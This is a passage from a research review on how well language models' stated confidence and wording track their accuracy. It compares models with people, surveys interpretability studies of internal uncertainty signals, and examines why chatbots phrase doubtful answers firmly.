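| All three agree | 93% | 7% |
| Two against one | 70% | 30% |

In experiments, Koriat found that on misleading questions, where most people chose the wrong answer, those who chose it were more confident than those who chose the right one. He concluded that confidence follows the popular answer, which is correct for most questions.

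The choice of questions therefore affects discrimination as well as overconfidence. If a fifth of the questions in the example are misleading, answers backed by all three considerations are right 76% of the time and the rest 62%, so confidence is still useful. If half are misleading, both figures are 50%, and confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A test built around popular misconceptions can make people's confidence look uninformative, even though their confidence would be a useful guide on everyday questions.

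Asking other people may not correct a shared error, because they draw on the same misleading considerations. Their agreement can even make someone more confident in the error. Wixted and Wells write that hearing that another witness identified the same suspect is one of the things that can later raise a witness's confidence, though it doesn't make the original identification more accurate.

### The human baseline

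People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but they are often overconfident, particularly on hard questions. Both tendencies vary with the conditions, so no single figure can serve as a human baseline. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and record their confidence before any feedback. It would also use the same measure of confidence for both, whether ratings or spontaneous phrasing. Most of the human evidence comes from studies that asked people to rate their certainty, and much less is known about how often the phrases people choose for themselves accompany correct answers.

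## The view that models are no worse than people

Supporters of this view argue that overconfidence is a poor reason to single out language models, because people are overconfident too. They add that when people and models answer the same questions, a model's confidence ratings can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as a person's can. Most studies of models' confidence don't include people, so the argument depends on the few that do.

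### Five tasks for people and chatbots

For *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. They used the best free version of each chatbot at the time and typed in the prompts themselves.

| Task | People | Chatbots | Times each chatbot did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the winners of American football games | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5, Google Bard | 9 or 10 |
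| Predict the winners of nine Oscars | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 15 |
| Say what 20 quick sketches show | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 |
| Answer 22 trivia questions | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |
| Answer 30 questions about an unnamed university | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100 |

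The last two tasks offered two options per question. One trivia question was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 had). The questions about the university used unpublished data, such as the average grades of its sports teams, so nobody could look up the answers.

Participants rated the chance that each answer was right. Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC from these ratings in two ways. The first figure in each cell below comes from pooling all the answers from people, or from all runs of one chatbot. The second is the average of separate scores for each person or run.

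| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.62 | | |
| Oscars | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.63 | | |
| Sketches | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.83 | | |
| Trivia | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| University | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

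Cash and colleagues conclude that models may have a slight advantage over people. Across both methods, models did better than people in 10 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. But the advantage comes entirely from the pooled figures, where models did better in 6 comparisons and worse in none. In the separate scores, they did better in 4 and worse in 4.

Pooling puts people at a disadvantage because they use the rating scale differently from one another. Suppose Ann rates her wrong answers at 60% and her right ones at 70%, while Ben rates his at 80% and 90%. Each has a perfect AUROC of 1. If each has as many right answers as wrong ones, their pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because Ben's wrong answers rank above Ann's right ones. A chatbot tends to use the scale in much the same way from run to run, so pooling lowers its AUROC less. Cash and colleagues treat the scores calculated separately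 for each person as secondary because each person answered too few questions to make them reliable. But these scores better reflect the situation of someone listening to a friend whose habits they know.

People also got only about 52% of the trivia and university questions right, barely better than guessing. Their low AUROC on these two tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well they judge answers to questions they know something about. Both people and chatbots did much better on the sketches, but Gemini's score there is unreliable because it identified only about 28 of 600.

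The large number of runs can also make the results look more precise than they are. A chatbot tends to repeat itself, so 100 runs of one model provide much less independent evidence than 100 people.

### Estimates before and after the task

In the last three tasks, participants predicted their total score after a short practice round with feedback. They then did the main task without feedback and estimated how many answers they had got right. The "average miss" is the average distance between a person's or run's estimate and actual score.

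| Task | Participant | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after | Average miss, before | Average miss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47 | 3.67 |
| | Gemini | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10 | 13.47 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 3.51 | 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 3.39 | 3.42 |
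| | Gemini | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 4.94 | 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 2.15 | 1.44 |
| | Claude Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| University (30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 4.84 | 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 6.39 | 6.62 |
| | Gemini | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 1.57 | 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 3.98 | 3.64 |

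People lowered their estimates after every task. This clearly made the estimates more accurate for the sketches and probably for the university questions, but on trivia people overcorrected and thought they had done worse than chance. Gemini's estimates rose after all three tasks and became less accurate each time. On the sketches, it identified fewer than one in 20 on average, yet its estimate rose from 10 to more than 14. ChatGPT's estimates also became less accurate on two of the tasks. By contrast, Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate both times, and Claude Sonnet's did once.

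With the football and Oscars tasks included, the models' average miss was smaller than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about the same in 4 and larger in 7. But the average miss doesn't show the direction of the errors. In their predictions before the trivia task, ChatGPT and the typical person were both off by about 3.4 or 3.5 questions. People erred in both directions, so their average prediction was almost exactly right, while nearly all of ChatGPT's misses were overestimates.

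### Evidence from other comparisons

Steyvers and Peters also write that people's and models' confidence can indicate accuracy similarly well, but they cite an earlier version of Cash and colleagues' study, so this is not separate evidence. They add that confidence may arise in similar ways, since estimating a model's confidence by repeated sampling resembles Koriat's self-consistency model of human confidence. But they think important differences remain. For example, models are more likely than people to confuse a speaker's belief with their own when they interpret an uncertain statement.

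The strongest evidence against this view comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions unlikely to be in the models' training data. People got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%, so they overestimated their accuracy by 4 points. The five models, all from the GPT and Llama families, overestimated theirs by 20 to 60 points.

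This conflicts less with Cash and colleagues' results than it seems to. After the university questions, people overestimated their scores by about 4 percentage points and ChatGPT by about 22, a gap similar to the one Sun and colleagues found. Claude Sonnet overestimated its score by only 3 points, but Sun and colleagues tested no Claude models. So whether models look worse than people depends heavily on which models a study includes.

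Sun and colleagues also found that people and models differed most when they were less than fully confident. When people said they were certain, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. For each 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's fell by about 25. Answers that GPT-4o rated at 90% were therefore right only about 55% to 60% of the time. A reader who took the 90% at face value would be badly misled, but one who knew the pattern could treat it as a strong warning.

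Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models showed the same hard-easy effect as people. One task was to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. When the guess had to be within a year, the models put their chance of being right at 34% on average, but the true chance was about 10%. The resemblance to people doesn't show that confidence arises in the same way, because, as Michael and colleagues point out, any confidence rating that responds only loosely to difficulty will produce the same pattern.

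Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, instead found that models' confidence varies less with difficulty than people's does. Their human data came from a 2008 study that used different questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

Comparisons of newer models with people mostly report how high their confidence ratings are. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether comments contained faulty reasoning. Their average confidence ranged from about 4.0 to 4.7 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.9 for people. *PRAIB* (2026) compared models with human reviewers of the same scientific papers and also found that the models were more confident. It describes this as overconfidence, but higher confidence is overconfidence only if the models' judgements are not correspondingly more accurate.

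### The missing test of wording

All these studies compare ratings that people and models gave on request. The SimpleQA results showed that models' default wording can be a poorer guide to accuracy than the percentages they state, so a model that matches people on ratings may still do worse in ordinary conversation. People's wording may also convey less than their ratings, but nobody seems to have measured how much less on the same questions.

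*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) provides the closest evidence on people's own wording. It examined a large collection of text used to train language models and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. This suggests that people often hedge when they answer strangers online, but it does not show whether their hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

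A direct test would put the same open-ended questions to people and models in a typed chat, without mentioning confidence. Readers who did not know which answers came from people would rate how sure each one sounded, with the factual part hidden so they judged only the wording. Researchers would then calculate AUROC separately for each person and model, using questions on which both had similar accuracy. No such study has turned up. The claim that models are no worse than people has some support for confidence ratings but remains untested for wording.

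### The argument that models have no doubt to express

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reject the comparison between models and people. They argue that people monitor their own uncertainty, which leads them to check facts, revise assumptions or withhold judgement. They say that models "lack metacognition entirely", so a model that writes "I'm not sure" is producing a likely sequence of words rather than reporting an internal signal of doubt.

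The strongest version of this argument is consistent with every result in Cash and colleagues' study. A model may have learned only which topics people tend to hedge about, much like the rule about obscure people that worries Yona and colleagues. Its hedges could still be as informative as a person's on an ordinary test, but a good average score would not mean that listeners could trust them on unfamiliar questions.

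Some findings fit this account. Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or as a layperson, and the models reported higher confidence as experts even though their accuracy hardly changed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* had models rate their confidence in all four options of multiple-choice questions. The ratings should have added up to 100%, but when the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the confidence measure. People's probability judgements can be inconsistent too, as Cash and colleagues note, so inconsistency does not by itself rule out metacognition.

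Quattrociocchi and colleagues combine claims that experiments could refute with others that depend on definitions.

| Claim | Can evidence settle it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models' expressions of confidence carry no information about errors | Yes | Ratings beat chance for both chatbots on the sketches and for three of four on trivia |
| Models cannot assess how well they have done | Yes | Mixed: Haiku's estimates improved after both of its tasks, while Gemini's got worse after all three |
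| Models cannot withhold judgement | Yes, if "I don't know" counts as withholding it | Many models do abstain, some of them often |
| Nothing inside a model distinguishes true statements from false ones | Yes | Studies of activations and token probabilities can test this |
| A model's doubt is not real doubt, because models have no beliefs | No | Any result is compatible with it |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." A model must produce some text, but that text can be "I don't know". If that answer doesn't count as refraining, the claim is no longer testable, because it is true by definition. They also say that their broader concern, that fluent text replaces the work of judging evidence, "persists even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". Better calibration could not answer that concern, because it is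 about how people form beliefs rather than how well tone predicts accuracy.

Cash and colleagues take a position between these two. Following Koriat, they distinguish cues in the task, such as how hard a type of question usually is, from cues in the experience of answering, such as struggling to remember. Models can learn the first kind from text but probably lack the second. This would explain why ChatGPT and Gemini made reasonable predictions on some tasks but did not improve them after doing the tasks, though it does not explain why Haiku did improve.

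Newer models may also differ from the ones in these studies. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision.

### What differs for a listener

Even if people's and models' confidence ratings were equally accurate, someone listening to a person would often have more cues to how sure the speaker is. A speaker's pauses and tone can reveal doubt that her words omit, though writing lacks these cues. Steyvers and Peters note that people use response time to judge how much others know, but a chatbot's delay doesn't necessarily indicate how much it knows.

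People can also decline to answer, which most of these experiments did not allow. Declining makes the remaining answers more reliable without making people better calibrated. In Sun and colleagues' study, people rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50 guesses, and 54% of those guesses were right. If people had said "I don't know" instead of guessing, about 72% of their remaining answers would have been right, compared with 66% of all their answers. But their average confidence would have risen to about 81%, roughly doubling their overconfidence from 4 points to 8.

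Reputation also gives people a reason to be careful. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that people adjust the confidence they express to seem trustworthy or to protect their reputation. A model isn't harmed by a loss of reputation, although the company that sells it may be. But a chatbot's errors can be more predictable than those of a series of strangers. A user who learned that ChatGPT nearly always overestimates its score could discount its estimates, at least until an update changed its behaviour.

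Sun and colleagues' second experiment suggests that people do not discount models' answers enough. Participants answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by about 6 to 7 points, but their confidence by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence rating. Answers in which the models were 80% to 90% confident did not make participants more accurate, but still made them more confident.

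## Does the model hold information about its errors that its wording leaves out?

When a model gives a firmly worded wrong answer, it may have had no usable sign that the answer was wrong, or its computations may have contained such a sign without affecting its wording. Yona and colleagues' defence of "honest mistakes" applies only in the first case. The two explanations predict different results in three kinds of test.

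| Test | No usable sign | A sign that doesn't reach the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the model's activations to spot wrong answers | It does no better than chance | It does better than the wording |
| Ask the same question many times | Wrong answers recur as steadily as right ones | Wrong answers vary more |
| Make the wording depend on internal confidence | New hedges fall on right and wrong answers alike | New hedges fall mostly on wrong answers |

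Some results already described show that models sometimes hold information about their errors that their wording leaves out. GPT-3.5's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than readers of its explanations could, and Mielke and colleagues predicted a chatbot's correctness from its internal states as early as 2020. It is still uncertain which errors can be detected from such information, and whether it reflects what the model knows or only how difficult the question is.

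### A direction for expressed doubt

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of a model's activations that controls how much doubt it expresses. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B short factual questions and told them to hedge when uncertain. A larger Llama model then rated the doubt in each answer on a scale equivalent to one minus decisiveness.

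The researchers took the questions that drew the most doubtful answers and those that drew the firmest. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

Direction = average activations for doubtful answers − average activations for firm answers

Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations as it wrote made its answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction taken from one set of questions also worked on two other sets. The judge model might have been responding to some other property of the text, so Ji and colleagues also used a second method to find the direction, based on each answer's similarity to stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that direction also increased expressed doubt.

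They then compared expressed doubt with internal uncertainty. For each question they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the semantic entropy:

Semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in the group) × ln(share of answers in the group)

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ in meaning. When asked to name the famous piece in Rimsky-Korsakov's opera about Tsar Sultan, Llama gave ten replies with ten different meanings, and only one named "Flight of the Bumblebee".

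Semantic entropy and expressed doubt were only moderately correlated. The correlation averaged about 0.3 across three question sets for each of the three small models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, with individual results from 0.05 to 0.71. Refusals account for some of the mismatch. A model that says "I don't know" ten times expresses great doubt but has an entropy of 0, because all ten replies mean the same thing. The lowest correlation, 0.05, came from Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions. But Mistral refused only 15% of the same questions and its correlation was 0.15, so much of the mismatch must have another cause.

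Ji and colleagues found that a large gap between semantic entropy and expressed doubt helped to identify hallucinations. Averaged over the three small models and three question sets, AUROC was 0.67 for either measure alone and 0.72 for the two together. They define hallucinations as wrong answers given instead of refusals, which puts refusals in the same class as right answers. Expressed doubt can therefore raise the score by predicting refusals, without separating right answers from wrong ones. That probably explains why expressed doubt did so much better than entropy for Qwen on PopQA (0.76 against 0.53), where refusals were common.

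Some of the information was present before the model began to answer. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate both quantities from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the question. The estimates predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of about 0.74 on two question sets, but only 0.57 on the third.

### Adjusting the wording to fit the uncertainty

To test whether the model's wording could be made to reflect this information, Ji and colleagues added the direction to the activations whenever a detector flagged a likely hallucination. They added it more strongly when the gap between semantic entropy and expressed doubt was wider. The table gives averages over the three question sets, as shares of all questions. Almost no wrong answers contained a hedge before the adjustment.

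| Model | Firm wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers, after | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Firm wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, or about 12 percentage points. Slightly more than half of that drop came from refusals rather than hedged answers.

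The refusals are good evidence that the models hold information about their errors that their wording leaves out. For every 100 questions, the models refused about 8 more than before, and gave about 6.5 fewer wrong answers and 1.5 fewer right ones. About four-fifths of the new refusals therefore replaced wrong answers. If the models had refused at random, only about 45% would have, because about 45% of the original answers were wrong.

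The choice of direction explains only part of the drop in firm wrong answers. When the researchers pushed Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction on the same flagged replies, firm wrong answers on TriviaQA still fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction. On the other two question sets, the random push produced 35% to 40% of the real direction's effect. Disturbing an uncertain answer is apparently sometimes enough to change it.

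### Firm wording as the default

A sign of doubt inside a model could fail to reach its wording if the model uses firm wording by default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found this default in Qwen3-4B, a small model that they ran without step-by-step reasoning. They used puzzles whose facts determine how certain the answer should be. For example, if a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and is not in the white one, the correct reply is that it might be in the blue box.

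The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain puzzles when it answered in words, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers then used an auxiliary network to find features, which are recurring patterns in the activations, and identified 20 that strongly promoted words such as "might". Suppressing these features cut the share of correctly uncertain answers from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty changed nothing, which suggests that firm wording needs no special mechanism. Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected the wording of 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly expressed certainty.

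Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened the features only in cases they already knew to be errors, so the corrections don't show that the model can identify which answers need a hedge. The uncertainty in these puzzles comes from the text of the question, and uncertainty about a poorly learned fact may not activate the same features.

### The components that produce a stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the origin of inflated confidence ratings. They studied numbers, not wording. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B first answered a factual question, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To measure a model's leaning before it produced a number, the researchers compared the raw scores it gave to two groups of possible ratings:

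Leaning towards confidence = average score for ratings of 70 to 99 − average score for ratings of 0 to 30

For each wrong answer, the researchers ran the exchange twice, once with the model's own answer and once with the true answer in its place. They kept the cases in which the true answer sharply reduced the model's leaning towards confidence, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference.

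A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Keeping only 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of it, and cutting them removed 74% to 79% of the leaning towards confidence. Largely the same components appeared on all three question sets. They overlapped little with the components that retrieve the answer. In Qwen, the two top-ten lists shared about three components.

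These results could mean that the components detect whether an answer is true. The researchers tested this on Qwen by substituting other answers. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had answered "architect".

| Substituted answer | Example | Average change in leaning | Top ten components in common with the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
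| The truth in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components express confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

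"Committed to" could mean more than one thing, however. The substituted answers also appeared in the exchange as the model's own, so a general tendency to stand by its previous statements would have protected them too. The model had produced only "architect" unprompted, presumably because it assigned that answer a higher probability than the others. The components may therefore respond to the probability the model assigns to an answer. If so, the high rating does reflect part of the model's internal state, but the model assigned the higher probability to a false answer.

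The choice of cases also limits the conclusion. The researchers kept only errors for which the truth lowered confidence, so the first row of the table was bound to be negative. They set aside errors for which the truth raised confidence, meaning that the model rated the true answer more highly than its own. An analysis of those errors found a different set of components, with no overlap in the top ten.

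Weakening the components improved calibration, but not always by making better use of hidden information. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the components' output with a fixed average cut calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment gave a larger calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). Since the Brier score combines calibration with resolution, the ratings must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well with the fixed average than with the gentler adjustment.

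It is unclear how far any of this applies to hedges and boosters. In Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment, strengthening the uncertainty features corrected nearly every answer whose wording was overconfident, but only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings. At least in that model, wording and ratings respond differently to the same internal change.

### Knowledge of the question or of oneself

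A model could learn from its training text which kinds of questions people tend to get wrong. A sign that its answer is likely to be wrong may therefore reflect how hard the question is rather than any knowledge the model has about itself.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict with a yes or no whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

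For one or two models on each question set, the researchers repeated the yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses to predict whether that model would be right. They compared this prediction with the average judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used only surface features of the question, such as its length. The table gives each method's AUROC.

| Questions | Model | Its own judgement | All models' judgements | Question text alone |
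|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

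The models' combined judgement predicted each model's success about as well as, or better than, that model's own judgement. This alone is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because averaging many opinions reduces noise. Someone's acquaintances might together predict her exam results better than she could.

Moran and Whiting tested this more directly by comparing pairs of models. They checked whether a model did better than the other on questions that it estimated it could answer and the other estimated it could not. The correlation was close to zero (0.04 on general knowledge and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics), and it disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy. A model's estimates therefore matched the other model's performance about as well as they matched its own.

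The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where a correlation of 0.07 remained even between equally accurate models. The researchers traced this correlation to pairs in which only one model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether it could solve a problem, that model often just solved it and reported the result.

A model could seem to predict its own errors when it is only detecting which questions are hard. In an invented example, two models each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right, though not the same ones. Each judges that it will get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. These judgements predict its own successes with an AUROC of 0.81, which looks like good self-knowledge, but they predict the other model's successes equally well. Hedges based on difficulty alone would miss errors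 specific to one model and errors on hard questions that look easy.

The experiment covers only what models said when asked, so it can't rule out information in their activations that they didn't express. The text the models wrote while deciding shows some sign of unused information. A simple classifier that used the question and counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in that text reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79 on three of the question sets. The models' own yes-or-no judgements scored 0.47 to 0.63 on the same sets. The question alone gave 0.63 to 0.66, so the models' reasoning added information beyond the question's difficulty, though the classifier had the advantage of learning from graded answers.

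### Guesses and stable false beliefs

Both explanations can be right if they apply to different errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess "Portland" when completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is using a strong link it learned in training, but that link exists because he lived there. "Dar es Salaam" as the capital of Tanzania may be an error of the second kind.

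To sort errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the sentence. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated, meaning the model had hardly used the name. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, except the refusal rates, for which the researchers do not specify a model.

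| | Errors driven by an association | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number, among 12,293 questions | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods, against right answers | 0.48 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Share refused after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

Unassociated errors fit the idea that a model can hold a sign of an error without expressing it. Their activations differ clearly from those behind right answers, and a model can learn to act on the difference. The difference is small for errors driven by an association, because the model recalls "Chicago" in much the same way as it would recall a fact. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true.

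The high detection rate for unassociated errors may again partly reflect question difficulty. For subjects with the fewest visits to their Wikipedia pages, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were right. A detector that only recognised obscure subjects would therefore catch many of these errors.

This division should largely coincide with the one between guesses that vary and answers that stay the same, since a model with no relevant information is unlikely to answer Portland consistently rather than Denver. The match is not exact, because the researchers took only the model's single most likely answer to each question. If the two do largely coincide, repeated sampling, which several measures of internal confidence rely on, would detect the guesses but miss the false associations.

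Ji and colleagues found errors that repeated sampling missed. When asked "What is a third divided by a half?", Llama repeatedly calculated 3 ÷ 0.5 and answered 6, but the correct answer is two-thirds. The semantic entropy was 0, so their method would not add a hedge. Other apparent errors were grading mistakes, such as a correct definition of "fission" that the answer key did not accept. In one case, the model's main answer about the origin of a dye was "quinoline", while all ten samples gave the correct answer, "quinine". The entropy was again 0, but comparing the samples with the main answer, as Yona and colleagues do, would have exposed the error.

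A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that models consistently answered correctly, then placed them in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors had high internal confidence, measured by token probabilities or semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025), which uses a very similar method, reports 9% to 43%.

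These confident errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the sets of confident errors in two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors of the same size. The model could produce the right answer in other circumstances, so it had the knowledge needed to correct the error, but its confidence in the wrong answer did not reflect this. In such cases, sampling the same prompt again would seldom help, but rewording the question might.

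The mix of errors determines how much a model's wording could improve if it reflected all the information in its activations. In Cheang and colleagues' data for Llama, 16% of errors came from an association. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 for those errors and 0.90 for the rest, its overall AUROC is 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.85. Despite this good overall score, a model that used the detector to decide when to hedge would still state most of its false associations firmly.

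Such errors are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up about 1% of the model's errors on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known ones, where the model was right about half the time.

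## What pushes models towards confident wording

Models state many doubtful answers firmly, even when their activations, or their answers to the same question asked repeatedly, show signs of doubt. Researchers have proposed several causes at different stages of building and using a chatbot. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's preferences between replies, and use test scores to decide which versions to keep. The finished model answers users in a chat format that labels each message as the user's or the model's.

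### Imitating the tone of the training text

Pretraining text mostly records what its writers knew. A biographer who has found someone's date of birth states it plainly, and one who hasn't usually leaves it out. A model trained on thousands of biographies therefore learns that dates of birth appear in plain statements. If a user then asks about a person whose date of birth was not in the text, the model has learned how to word the answer but not the date itself, so it uses the plain wording typical of biographies even when it is guessing.

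Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that fits this account. They distinguish patterns a model can learn from many examples, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, the share of these facts that a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the text has no errors and includes statements such as "I don't know". The proof doesn't cover tone, but a plain tone is the kind of pattern a model can learn.

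Some training text is worded more cautiously. In a 2023 study, Zhou counted markers in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The table shows uses per million words. The last row is her total for boosters minus "I know".

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, such as "I think" and "it might be" | 222 | 436 |
| All boosters | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
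| Boosters other than "I know" | 34 | 35 |

The difference in boosters comes entirely from "I know", which people asking for help probably often use to explain what they already understand. No single phrase accounts for the difference in hedges. A model that copied the tone of these answers would hedge fairly often, so imitation alone doesn't explain why chatbots rarely hedge. Encyclopedias and other plainly written sources may outweigh question-and-answer sites, but Zhou did not compare them.

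Imitation could also teach a model to use markers for purposes other than showing confidence. In a sample of questions, Zhou found that people often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, they often used "I think" to correct someone politely. Of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 negated it, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and three used it to express complete certainty.

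In the first of two experiments on how models treat markers, Zhou added the opening of an answer to each question and let the model continue. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time on average after a hedge and 40% after a booster. On trivia questions, GPT-4 was right 82% of the time after a hedge and 79% after a booster. These models therefore did not treat "I'm certain it's" as a phrase that usually comes before a correct answer. This fits the imitation account, but it doesn't show which features of the training text were responsible.

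The second experiment tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to use markers according to its own confidence. The prompt contained about 50 answered trivia questions. In one version, an answer had a booster if GPT-3 had given the correct answer a probability above 50%, and no marker otherwise. In the other, an answer had a hedge if that probability was below 50%. GPT-3 then answered 100 new questions.

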